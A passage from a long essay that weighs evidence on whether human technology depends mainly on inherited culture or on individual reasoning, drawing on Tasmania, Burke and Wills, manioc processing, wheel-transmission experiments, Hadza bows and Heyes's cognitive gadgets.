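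Some of the difference seems to be due to loss. Tasmanian sites contain bone tools that are at least 18,000 years old. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Meanwhile, stone tools became somewhat finer.

Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He leaves out children and older people and assumes that men and women did different work, which gives 800 to 1,000 potential learners for any one skill. Before the sea rose, Tasmanians could also have learned from people on the mainland. On his account, losing that contact reduced the number of learners below the threshold for the hardest skills, but not for the easier ones.

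Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up certain practices because they were no longer worth the effort. One has argued that grease and ochre on the skin might protect people from the weather better than clothing does. Henrich replies by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, where the climate is at least as harsh and people hunted similar animals. The Fuegians had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. Making a bone-tipped arrow took them 14 steps and seven different tools. There were also at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they had contact with peoples to the north. The comparison is evidence against climate as the whole explanation, but it can't show that population was the cause, because the two places differ in many ways.

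Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject Henrich's reading of the Tasmanian evidence. They argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact we know the Tasmanians stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. Later Tasmanians wove baskets and built bark canoes, which look harder to make. If the harder skills survived and the easier one died out, the pattern is the opposite of what Henrich's model predicts.

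Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answer many of Vaesen's criticisms in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* but leave Tasmania for a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depends on it. They do note that a tool has to be judged as part of the set of techniques it belongs to. Henrich had suggested that people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, which would take more skill than sharpening a bone. But hide clothing seldom survives in the ground, so the suggestion is hard to check.

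The evidence on fishing is also uncertain. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites by about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans reported that the islanders refused fish in disgust. One archaeologist has proposed that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Nobody has measured α or β for any Tasmanian skill, so for now Tasmania is better as an illustration of the model than as a test.

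### Who learns from whom

Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In simulations where children copied only their parents, or where everyone copied the most common behaviour, larger populations were no more skilled than smaller ones. They add that field studies suggest people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents.

Henrich had already considered a population in which people sometimes copy the best person and otherwise copy their parents. Skill then changes more slowly, but the threshold stays the same. If nobody ever copies the best person, skill doesn't change at all, as in Vaesen's parents-only simulation. However, Henrich's result relies on children matching their parents' skill on average. If children also lost some skill on average when copying their parents, the threshold would change.

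Henrich and colleagues have better evidence on how people learn. They argue that children usually begin with their parents and later turn to someone more skilled. The Aka, Central African foragers, told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, but young men also learned hunting from great elephant hunters. People's memories of their teachers may also be unreliable. In another study in the Congo Basin, people said that they had learned their food taboos from their parents, but the anthropologist Robert Aunger found that adult children's taboos often didn't match their parents'. The model's assumption is too simple, but a weaker version of it looks realistic.

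### Comparing real populations

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the predicted effect in ten island societies in Oceania, where populations are easier to define because the sea limits contact. They counted the kinds of tools each society used to get food from the sea. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tools and more complex ones, as did islands with more contact with others. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five times as many kinds of tools, which is the slow rise one would expect if the effect depends on the logarithm of population.

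Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Kline and Boyd's study and one of 45 small-scale societies that produced their own food supported the prediction that larger populations have more complex technology. Of the six that did not support it, four linked complex technology only to environmental risk, such as an unreliable food supply. Vaesen and colleagues add that neither of the two supporting studies accounted for specialisation. A large society can support full-time blacksmiths or carpenters, who improve because they practise more, and this could produce the same correlation.

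Henrich and colleagues reply that the negative studies measured the wrong thing. The model depends on how many people share information, which can be far more than the number in one community. One dataset treated nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, even though Shoshone groups intermarried and held rituals together. The population counts were also doubtful. The source behind most of the negative results agreed with an independent review on only one of 15 Californian peoples. For another, it listed 360 people and the review listed 3,900.

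Errors that large could easily hide a real effect, so the six negative results are weaker evidence than they appear. But the reply also makes the theory harder to refute. Unless researchers decide in advance who belongs to a network, they can explain away any failed prediction by redrawing the network's boundaries.

Henrich and colleagues also point to Polynesian languages, which gain new words faster when they have more speakers, and to large cities, which produce more patents. The languages are more useful evidence than the cities, because a community of speakers has fairly clear boundaries, while inventive people often move to large cities.

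Adrian Bell studied how skills spread among women in Tonga who were learning a traditional weaving technique. Their levels of skill fitted the lopsided Gumbel curve, and his estimates of α and β implied that the skill could decline if the teachers weren't good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact, and later began to reconstruct it from a tattered specimen in a museum.

### Experiments on groups

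Researchers can fix the size of a population in the laboratory and control who sees whose work. Derex and colleagues did this in 2013 with a computer game played in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Every group saw how to make a simple tool that earned little and a complex one that earned more. Small groups were much more likely than large ones to lose the complex tool and fall back on the simple one, as Henrich's model predicts.

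Muthukrishna and his colleagues asked ten generations of five people to reproduce a picture using unfamiliar software and to leave instructions for the next generation. In one version, each newcomer could learn from one member of the previous generation, and in the other from all five. By the end, the least skilled person in the five-teacher version did better than the most skilled person in the one-teacher version. In a separate experiment, the first generation were experts at tying climbing knots. Skill fell faster and further over later generations when each learner had only one teacher.

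However, more contact is not always better. When Derex and Boyd compared groups of the same size, people in fully connected groups quickly copied whoever was doing best, and the groups lost most of their variety of approaches. Partly connected groups kept more of that variety and reached complex solutions that the fully connected groups did not find.

Accuracy had a less clear effect in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (Zwirner and Thornton, 2015). People built baskets from everyday materials to carry as much rice as possible. In chains of six, people could examine earlier baskets, watch earlier builders or be taught by them, depending on the chain. Another ten people worked alone and built six baskets each. The last basket carried more than the first in eight of the ten chains that examined baskets, eight of those that watched builders and seven of those with teaching. Teaching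 mainly made baskets stronger. Excluding the first basket in each chain, only one of the 50 baskets in the teaching chains broke, compared with 14 in the chains where people could only examine earlier baskets. But all ten people who worked alone also improved, so improvement along a chain doesn't prove that the task needed culture.

Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues, in *Cultural evolution*, discuss the related problem that a group that does better than a lone person in an hour may only have been faster. The lone person might have done as well with more time. A fairer comparison would give one person as much time as all the members of the group put together.

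Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, doubt that even this would be fair. In their experiment, 570 people worked alone, in chains or in groups to discover tools and use them to make virtual totem poles. Scores rose along the chains and were higher in groups of four than in groups of two. But someone who works alone for a long time gets more practice, forgets less between attempts and may become bored, while group members waste time on problems that others have already solved. Derex and colleagues conclude that no laboratory experiment can establish what a person could achieve alone in a lifetime.

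## What people manage without inherited knowledge

Henrich uses many cases of explorers stranded without food to argue that people do poorly when they lack inherited knowledge. Such cases are a longer and harsher test than any laboratory can set. One of the best documented is that of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861.

### Burke and Wills at Cooper Creek

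Burke's expedition set out from Melbourne in 1860 to cross the continent. Burke left some of his men at a depot on Cooper Creek and went on to the north coast with Wills, John King and Charles Gray. Gray died on the way back. The other three reached the depot on the evening of 21 April and found that the men waiting there had left that same day.

Those men had buried some flour, oatmeal, rice, sugar and dried meat, which Burke thought he could make last forty days. The three tried to reach a cattle station about 150 miles away, but one of their two camels sank in quicksand, the other collapsed, and the channels they were following ran out into dry plains.

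The Yandruwandha, the Aboriginal people of the creek, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose hard spore cases people grind into flour. The explorers wanted to gather it themselves but, according to King's account, *Narrative of John King*, could not make their hosts understand this. Wills went looking for the plant on 10 May and found none. A week later King noticed what he took for clover, looked more closely and saw the spore cases.

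Collecting nardoo cases was slow. Yandruwandha women swept them up with brooms of cane grass, while the explorers presumably picked them up one at a time (Phoenix, 2017, *More like a picnic party*). The men had no grinding stone at first, so they boiled what they found. By late June they were living on almost nothing else. Wills wrote in his diary on 20 June, "I cannot understand this nardoo at all" (printed in Jackson, *the Australian Exploring Expedition of 1860*). He and Burke were dead about two weeks later. King went looking for the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party arrived in September.

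Many people believe the explorers poisoned themselves with nardoo, which contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* describes the plant as toxic unless people soak it first. If that were right, soaking nardoo would be a clear example of a custom that saves lives for reasons an outsider can't see.

Phoenix doubts that the explorers died because they prepared nardoo wrongly. In one version of that theory, the Yandruwandha made nardoo safe by cooking it and the explorers ate it raw. In another, the Yandruwandha washed the poison out with water and the explorers baked it instead. But the Yandruwandha ate nardoo both as a watery porridge and as baked cakes, and they gave Wills both. Phoenix accepts that a lack of vitamin B1 may have contributed to the deaths. The men were also very short of energy. A chemist found only 128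 kilocalories in 100 grams of nardoo, so the 600 to 750 grams that each man ate daily gave him about 770 to 960 kilocalories. He would have needed about 2.2 kilograms a day to get enough energy.

The explorers didn't know where nardoo grew, how to harvest it quickly, or how to get enough other food to go with it, but they probably weren't missing a secret recipe.

### From starving explorers to the limits of intellect

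Henrich's argument from such cases, which The Scholar's Stage's *tradition is smarter than you are* summarises, runs roughly as follows.

1. The explorers were intelligent adults with every reason to find food.
2. People with no better brains were living in the same places.
3. The explorers starved all the same.
4. If human intellect could work out how to live in a new environment, they would have worked it out.

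He concludes that the local people survived through inherited knowledge and not through intellect.

Burke's party had a motive to learn how to live there, but they spent much of their first month trying to leave. They were also in poor health. King told a commission of inquiry that all three had been extremely weak for about ten days before they reached the depot (Burke & Wills Web, *Minutes of Evidence*). Welch, a member of the rescue party, thought King had failed to catch the local game partly because he was weak, but mainly because he had no experience of living in the bush.

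Burke also drove away people who could have helped. When a Yandruwandha man took an oilcloth from the camp, Burke fired over his head. That night a large group came back with cooked fish, and Burke knocked the nets out of their hands and shouted to King to shoot. King explained that Burke feared that if he became too friendly, they would always be at the camp. King later survived by making friends with the Yandruwandha. He shot crows for his hosts and treated a woman's sore arm, and they gave him fish and nardoo, so he could depend on their knowledge without having to learn much of it.

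The Yandruwandha did live at the creek, though less comfortably than some retellings suggest. Phoenix objects to calling it a land of plenty, because even in a good season they relied on nardoo, a poor food that takes a lot of work.

There is also a problem with how Henrich's cases come to be known. An expedition that starves gets into the history books, and one that muddles through may not. To find out how often strangers fail, someone would have to count all the stranded parties, including people like Alexander Selkirk, who lived alone on a Pacific island for more than four years from 1704. (Selkirk had a musket, and earlier sailors had left goats there, so he wasn't relying on intellect alone either.)

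The last step is the weakest. Burke and Wills died about six weeks after finding nardoo, and their party had only three men, all of them sick. Phoenix writes that the Yandruwandha built up their knowledge over more than 28,000 years, as the region slowly dried out. We can learn very little from the party's failure about what a few dozen healthy families could work out in ten years.

A newcomer does not have to reinvent the local technique in full. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich describes the daunting method Inuit hunters use to catch seals, which includes checking the breathing hole with a curved piece of caribou antler and using a harpoon with a spike of polar-bear bone. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes the passage at length. But a starving sailor only needs to kill a seal, and a cruder method would be enough for that.

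Part of the argument still holds. Nobody supposes that the Yandruwandha had better brains than Burke and Wills, so inherited knowledge is the obvious explanation for why one group could feed itself there and the other couldn't. But the case doesn't show how the Yandruwandha's ancestors acquired that knowledge.

### Manioc

Manioc, also called cassava, is a better test, because whole populations have had centuries to work out how to eat it safely. The bitter varieties of this starchy root from the Americas contain a lot of cyanide, bound in other compounds. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash them to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but the starch and fibre must stand for two more days before baking. Henrich reports that Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

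Grating helps because it breaks open the plant's cells and mixes the cyanide compounds with an enzyme that releases the cyanide. Heat disables this enzyme before it has finished, so the seemingly obvious shortcut of boiling whole roots works less well. *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, a food safety review, reports that boiling, baking or frying fresh roots usually leaves half or more of the cyanide behind.

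A cook would have great difficulty discovering this for herself, because boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents the vomiting and stomach trouble that would warn her. If she skipped the grating and the two-day wait, nobody in her family would fall ill that week, and she would save several hours a day. The nerve damage and swollen necks may appear years later, when she has little reason to blame the manioc.

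Henrich treats the introduction of manioc to Africa as a natural experiment. Portuguese traders took the plant to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods for processing it. It spread widely, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in parts of the continent. The comparison is imperfect because Amazonian peoples may also have evolved some ability to cope with cyanide, which would make their methods look more effective than they are.

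Maize provides a similar case in a rich, literate country. Mexicans traditionally soaked it in water with burnt seashells, which makes one of its vitamins available to the body. Europeans adopted the crop without the soaking. Slate Star Codex cites official American figures of three million cases of vitamin deficiency and up to 100,000 deaths. Scientists did not identify the missing vitamin until 1937. A lack of time or clever people can't explain that failure.

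### Somebody had to begin

Yet people have solved the manioc problem more than once. Some African groups have developed effective methods of their own, although Henrich notes that these are spreading slowly. Hoffman points out in *Reason isn't magic* that the original growers also found a way to leach out the poison, probably over hundreds of years.

Early growers may have learned to detoxify manioc gradually. They could have started with low-cyanide kinds, which people usually just boil, and added steps as they moved to more productive and more poisonous ones. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why “Bitter” Cassava?*, note that the Tukanoans mainly grow the toxic kinds even though milder ones are available. Higher yields may be one reason, according to *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*. Nobody recorded how detoxification developed, so this gradual path is only a guess, but an observant person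 could have worked out each step. Some steps may have needed little insight, since people in laboratory experiments have improved a device without learning why it works.

Stone tools suggest a similar mixture. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, think that early humans could have made the oldest flaked tools largely by themselves. Modern people find them easy to make, and a bonobo raised by humans has made similar ones. But fixing a stone point to a wooden shaft, a later technique, requires separately prepared parts and an adhesive, and learners seem to need a teacher.

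O'Madagain and Tomasello add that innovation sped up once people began to give one another reasons for doing things in a particular way. That explanation is cultural, but it also depends heavily on individual intellect, because a reason is useful only to someone who can judge whether it is good.

### Toddlers and apes

If people depend heavily on what others know, children should be especially good at learning from others. Esther Herrmann and her colleagues tested this in 2007 by giving the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two quantities was larger, or choosing a tool that works. Others were social, such as copying a solution or using someone's pointing to find a reward.

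On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees each scored about 68%, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. Henrich takes this as evidence that humans are born with a superior ability to learn from other people, rather than a generally superior intellect.

The children in this comparison were all the same age, while the apes ranged from juveniles to adults, so the equal scores on physical tasks compare very young humans with many much older animals. The testers were also human, and Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the children were dealing with their own species while the apes had to read the signals of another. The apes did well on physical tasks with the same testers, so they weren't simply too nervous to perform. But that doesn't answer the objection, because following a human's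 pointing depends on understanding humans, while comparing two piles of food does not. Apes raised among humans copy much better than other apes, which suggests that unfamiliarity with humans accounts for at least some of the gap.

Even if the scores are fair, they cover only children aged two and a half. Human adults solve physical problems that no ape can solve, and that ability could come from later brain development, years of learning, or both. The study is good evidence that humans surpass apes in social skills early in life, but it can't show that adults are poor at reasoning for themselves.

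### Reasoning from tracks

Louis Liebenberg, who spent years with hunters in the Kalahari, argues in *The Art of Tracking* (1990) that foragers reason much as scientists do. When an animal's trail disappears, as it often does on hard ground, a skilled hunter uses the last clear signs and his knowledge of the animal and the terrain to work out where it was probably heading, then looks for fresh tracks there. If he finds none, he gives up that idea and tries another. He has formed a hypothesis about something he can't see, drawn a prediction from it and tested it.

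Liebenberg also describes a hunter who told him that a lark's song dries out the soil. Two others disagreed, saying that the sun dries the soil and the bird only tells people that it is happening. They had distinguished the cause of the drying from a sign of it without any schooling in logic.

In *Rationality* (2021), Pinker uses Liebenberg's hunters as evidence that this kind of thinking is part of human nature. He uses the Yanomamö armadillo hunt in much the same way.

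Tracking depends on a great deal of learning. Henrich points out that hunters are at their strongest in their twenties but do not bring home the most meat until about 30, because success depends so much on know-how. Experienced hunters can teach a young man what a kudu's print looks like and where kudu go in the heat of the day, but he has to work out for himself where a particular kudu went that morning.

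A tracker also learns within hours whether he was right, while a family eating badly prepared manioc may not find out for decades. This difference explains much of why the evidence seems mixed. The premise that people do poorly without inherited knowledge is strong for finished techniques with many steps, especially where mistakes take years to show, but weaker for first steps. Even Burke's party, ill and with only weeks to live, found the nardoo, tried boiling it and then pounded it into flour. New domains include problems with both fast and slow feedback. A faulty computer program often fails at once, while a new drug's harm may take years to appear.

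## Improving a technology without understanding it

A cook can make manioc safe without knowing what each step does. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue that people can also improve a technique without understanding it. If hunters keep copying whichever bow happens to shoot best, their descendants may all have excellent bows without anyone ever having known why they work so well. If most technology developed this way, it would owe little to individual insight.

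Causal understanding of a technique means knowing why it works in enough detail to predict what a change to it would do. Researchers can measure it by showing people two versions of a device and asking which will work better. Prediction gets harder when the parts of a device affect one another. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, give the example of a bow-maker who adjusts the string to make arrows faster but also makes the bow vibrate more, which leaves it worse overall.

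### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested the claim on university students in Lille, using a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each of its four spokes carried a weight with 12 possible positions, giving 12⁴ (20,736) arrangements. The researchers ran 14 chains of five students. Each student had five tries at making the wheel faster and learned its speed after each one. The next student in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds before starting. The researchers paid students partly for how well the next person did, which gave them a reason to pass on good arrangements.

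Two properties determine how fast the wheel goes. The first is its moment of inertia, or resistance to being spun up, which is lower when the weights are closer to the hub. The second is its centre of mass, or balance point, which is at the hub if all four weights are equally far out. Moving the top and downhill weights outwards shifts the balance point up and forwards, so the wheel tips downhill at the start and gains speed quickly. But moving any weight outwards also raises the moment of inertia, so the best wheel is a compromise. In Saral and colleagues' computer version of the task, the best arrangement had the bottom and uphill weights in position 1, next to the hub, the downhill weight in position 3 and the top weight in position 5.

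After their five tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. They could also answer "no difference". Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass.

Average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, closing just over 70% of the gap between the first generation's speed and the maximum of about 154. These speeds were low because the wheel rolled on its thin axle, and even a good one took about 25 seconds to descend the track. The average test score was 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth, while guessing would give about 3.3. The later students had much better wheels but apparently knew no more about them. A background in physics or engineering made no difference to the scores. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology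 without Really Understanding It*, Rachel Kendal of Durham University remarked that even these students did not find the task intuitive.

In another 14 chains, students also wrote a short theory of the wheel for the next person. Speed rose at about the same rate as before. Understanding again barely changed, although the last generation did slightly better than the last generation in the chains without theories. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about the moment of inertia, 17 received one about the centre of mass, and only six received one that covered both. The other 18 received an irrelevant theory.

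A theory that was half right narrowed what people tried. Students who read that the weights should be near the hub mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they rarely saw how unbalanced wheels performed. They did better than other students on the questions about inertia but worse on those about the centre of mass. Students who inherited a theory about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. So did students without any theory who happened to build only unbalanced wheels, which suggests that limited experience was the cause. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out with only two properties to learn, but if there were ten, a theory about one could keep people from learning about the other nine.

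### Why later versions disagreed

The Lille result was unwelcome to François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon, who had been collecting evidence that technology improves because people understand it. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes how they noticed that "no difference" was never the right answer. A student who expected the three answers to be right equally often would choose "no difference" about a third of the time, and so would score below 7 even if all their other answers were correct.

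The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel and wrote two new tests of 24 questions each, without the "no difference" option. They also tested a control group who had never worked with the wheel. In their results, published in 2021, understanding rose along with speed.

The flaw they found could not by itself hide a rise completely. If students in every generation wasted a third of their answers, scores would be lower, but if understanding rose, they would still rise about two-thirds as much. But a smaller rise is easier to miss, especially with only ten questions. The Lille data are compatible with a gain of up to a quarter of a point per generation, or one extra correct answer by the end of the chain. They are good evidence against a large rise in understanding, but not a small one.

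Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the task in Gothenburg with 90 participants in 18 chains. They asked about the same ten pairs but removed the "no difference" option, and had everyone write a theory. In six chains, the experimenter asked participants to explain their reasoning as they worked. In six others, participants passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two. Neither variation had a clear effect. Wheels became faster in all the chains, while scores on the ten questions rose only slightly.

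The team also marked each written theory from 0 to 4. The marks rose by about 0.4 per generation over the first four generations, then fell in the fifth, whose members knew that nobody would read what they wrote. Better theories were associated with faster wheels, but scores on the ten questions were not related to wheel speed or the quality of the theories. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measured the wrong skill, because people had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

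Marking theories also has a drawback, because each participant had read the previous person's theory, and a good sentence could pass down the chain without anyone understanding the wheel better. The three teams therefore disagree largely because they measured understanding differently. All three found that the wheels improved, but none could tell whether greater understanding led people to build faster wheels or whether inheriting faster wheels helped them understand more.

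### Removing anything to understand

Saral and colleagues got around this problem by varying whether there was anything to understand. In their first experiment, 450 people worked online in chains of five and earned up to 40 pence per try. One group adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. A second group moved four sliders that earned the same rewards, without being told about the wheel. For the third group, the researchers shuffled the rewards at random among the slider positions. Repeating an arrangement still earned the same amount, but no pattern could help anyone predict the reward for a new one.

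A second experiment, with another 450 people, used a wheel with one heavier weight and rewarded the slowest wheel that still reached the bottom. The table shows the average rise in reward from one generation to the next.

| | Fast wheel wanted | Slow wheel wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Visible wheel | 1.2 pence | 0.7 pence |
| Sliders with the wheel's rewards | 1.6 pence | 1.0 pence |
| Sliders with shuffled rewards | 1.3 pence | 1.0 pence |

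Rewards rose even with the shuffled sliders, because people kept arrangements that happened to produce high rewards. This is the clearest evidence that a population can improve something without understanding it. As with the rice baskets, though, a person working alone might have made improvements too.

People did earn more when there was a pattern to learn. Among those using sliders, the advantage was about 11 pence per try in the first experiment and 4 pence in the second. Part of the 11 pence was luck, because many people began with symmetrical arrangements, and in the first experiment a symmetrical wheel always rolled. In the second experiment, which removed this head start, the advantage came mainly from the first three generations. Later generations were trying arrangements close to ones that would not roll at all, so a rough idea of the pattern was no longer precise enough to help.

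### The technical-reasoning hypothesis

Osiurak and Reynaud (2019), in *The elephant in the room*, accept that nobody could learn everything needed to survive in even one habitat, but argue that everybody can learn any single piece of it through what they call technical reasoning, the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects. Someone who has cut tomatoes knows, perhaps without being able to put it into words, that cutting takes something thin, hard and sharp. To cut a wooden board, they apply the same principle, choose a saw, imagine what it will do, and think again if it fails. On this hypothesis, people need technical reasoning to copy a technique as well as to invent one, because a learner has to work out what each step achieves.

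Osiurak and Reynaud's hypothesis credits individuals with technical reasoning rather than general intelligence. They hold that this reasoning is specific to the physical world and separate from the reasoning people use on abstract puzzles. If so, it could help explain engineering but would explain much less about algebra. The slider experiments count against a separate ability, since people who could see a wheel earned no more than people who saw only sliders. Those who saw the wheel made more sensible first attempts, placing the weights to tip it the right way, but the others soon caught up.

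The hypothesis also leaves unclear what makes technical reasoning special. Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, points out that it could be a distinct way of thinking or ordinary reasoning applied to tools. Finding a brain region that becomes active when people think about tools does not show which is true, because a specialised region may still carry out a general kind of thinking.

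Bluet, Reynaud and colleagues (2025), in *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, scanned people's brains while they watched videos of toolmaking. The regions linked with technical reasoning were active when someone made a tool or taught the viewer how to make it. Contrary to the hypothesis, they were not active when people saw only the tool at three stages of its making. The researchers suspect that this was a poor test of working out how a tool was made, because people saw each stage for only a few seconds and had nothing to handle.

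*Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports another wheel experiment, in which Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues deliberately passed on incomplete or degraded information. Over the generations, the wheels still improved, people understood them better, and their solutions became more alike. If people had copied blindly, the faults in the information should have spread, so they were probably working out some of what was missing. But there are only a few good ways to arrange the weights, so people who simply kept their faster wheels would also have ended up with similar ones.

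Derex and Boyd reply in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far* that they never denied that reasoning plays a part. They claim that technology can improve without a matching improvement in understanding. They also object that laboratory devices are so simple that people can learn an unrealistic amount just by looking at them. Even someone who could work out how to build a kayak from driftwood and sealskin would not have time to work out everything else they needed in the Arctic.

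### Hadza bow-makers

Bows are a more realistic test, because people depend on them for food and spend years making them. Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived for several months with Hadza hunters in northern Tanzania and, working with Boyd, interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers aged 15 to 77. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* describes the study, published in 2021. The bow-makers predicted how small changes to a bow would affect the speed of the arrow or the noise of the shot. One question was about draw weight, the force needed to pull the string, and another was about brace height, the gap between the string and the bow at rest. A larger gap generally makes the arrow slower, because the string pushes it over a shorter distance.

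The makers understood only some of these trade-offs, and they seem to have made certain design choices out of custom rather than for performance. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no one stood out as an expert on how bows work. Hadza boys start making bows at about three, so decades of practice evidently do not fill the gaps. The sample questions were only about whether an arrow would go faster, slower or the same, so a man could answer correctly without explaining anything. This counts against a reply Osiurak and Reynaud might make, that craftsmen know more than they can put into words.

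These interviews are strong evidence that people can make and pass on an excellent bow with only partial understanding, but weaker evidence about how the bow was developed. Someone may have understood a feature when it was new, and later makers may have kept it but forgotten the reason for it. Harris does not think the evidence completely favours one side. He says that the people interviewed were more likely to have causal knowledge about some key features of Hadza bows and arrows than about others.

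### From wheels and bows to science

Derex and his colleagues chose the wheel partly because it has only two properties to understand. If students cannot work out these properties, they are unlikely to work out the many that matter in a bow. But each trial of the wheel also produces a result within half a minute, which makes trial and error unusually effective.

The students mostly built wheels that balanced at the hub or leaned forwards, as a good wheel should, rather than searching at random. In Saral and colleagues' first experiment, only 32% of unbalanced arrangements rolled at all, so most random tries would have failed. The Lille students improved the wheel without *increasing* their understanding, but the rough understanding they started with probably saved them a lot of failures. Derex and his colleagues could not tell whether that initial understanding came from an inborn sense of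 physics, everyday experience or school.

O'Madagain and Tomasello argue that understanding matters more when people pass on their reasons along with their techniques. Someone choosing a knot for a canoe can't wait for a storm to find out which is best, but they can ask other people why they chose theirs. Reasons also help when conditions change. Suppose an apprentice learns to wrap an arrow with sinew just below the stone tip and assumes that this holds the tip on. If she runs out of sinew, she may use a copper ring instead. But the sinew was mainly there to stop the shaft from splitting, so her first arrow breaks when it hits something. If she had known the reason, she would have chosen a wrapping that supports the shaft.

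People can improve the reasons too. In another of their examples, one generation thinks hawk feathers are best for arrows because hawks fly fast. Someone later realises that the feathers' twist is what matters, and that twisted turkey feathers work even better. Copying the best existing arrow would not have led anyone to use turkey feathers.

The Lille experiment tested something like this, and the inherited theories made little difference. But each student read only one short note by one person, who had made five attempts and usually misunderstood the wheel. Scientists compare rival explanations and design experiments to decide between them, so they are more likely to challenge a half-right theory. The six students who inherited a complete theory did build compact wheels that leaned forwards, as they should, though six is too few to rely on. The theories in Gothenburg improved, which is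 another small sign that a chain of people can refine an explanation.

Some scientific progress, like the improvement of the wheel, happens without understanding. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off, and nobody could explain why it worked until Niels Bohr did in 1913. But much of science aims to explain things, and an explanation can hardly improve unless someone's understanding does too. The argument that technology can improve without understanding therefore applies better to crafts, and to parts of engineering where people can test a change quickly, than to theoretical physics.

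That gives individual reasoning a larger role in science than in bow-making, but the reasoning still depends on culture. Scientists judge explanations with statistical methods that, as O'Madagain and Tomasello point out, probably no one could have invented in one lifetime.

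## Cognitive gadgets: ways of thinking learned from others

Scientists know about statistical tests and also think with them. Heyes (2019), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, makes the fullest case that people learn many of their ways of thinking from one another. She borrows Thomas Aquinas's image of the mind as a mill, with beliefs, ideas and skills as the grist, or grain, that it grinds. Most research on cultural evolution is about the grist. Heyes argues that culture also builds many of the mills, the mental mechanisms that process the grist, and she calls these mechanisms cognitive gadgets.

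### Reading as the clearest case

People have been writing for only about 6,000 years, too short a time for genes specialised for reading to evolve. Adults can't read unless someone has taught them, but once fluent, they can hardly look at a printed word without reading it. Lessons give them a new mechanism for turning marks into speech and meaning, and it works on text about any subject in a language they know.

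Literacy also shows that some supposed signs of an inborn ability are unreliable. Researchers have concluded that mindreading, the ability to work out what other people think and want, is an instinct. Their evidence is that it relies on particular brain areas and that many autistic people find it difficult. Heyes points out that, by the same reasoning, someone who didn't know the history of writing could conclude that reading is an instinct. Reading also relies heavily on particular brain areas, and some people have a heritable difficulty with it, dyslexia.

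In a commentary published with the précis, the psychologist Andrew Whiten suggests that reading may draw on an older ability to interpret animal tracks. Hunters can tell from marks in the dirt that a kudu with a lame calf went north an hour ago. If hunting favoured genes for interpreting abstract signs, those genes might now help children learn to read. Heyes can accept this, because she doesn't claim that culture creates a gadget by itself. She defines a gadget as a mechanism whose distinctively human features come mainly from selection among cultural variants, and an instinct as one whose distinctively human features come mainly from selection among genetic variants, and mechanisms can fall anywhere between the two.

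### How a mechanism could evolve culturally

Selection requires variants. For example, one person's reading mechanism may handle only regular spellings, while another's can also handle irregular ones such as "yacht". Heyes thinks mechanisms are easier to tell apart than beliefs, because psychologists can define each mechanism by the information it takes in and how it processes that information. Whiten doubts this and asks whether a bilingual person has one language gadget or two, and whether a child who learns irregular verbs has gained another. Heyes answers that only experiments can settle such questions.

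Children inherit gadgets from parents, other adults and one another. In Western societies, for example, a child begins to learn mindreading by talking with parents and other adults, and later develops it by talking with friends and reading fiction.

A child learning to read gradually builds a mental mechanism that resembles the one other readers have. Those readers can't transfer the mechanism directly, but they help the child learn by demonstrating, explaining, correcting and encouraging. The child has many lessons and usually several teachers, so one bad lesson does little harm.

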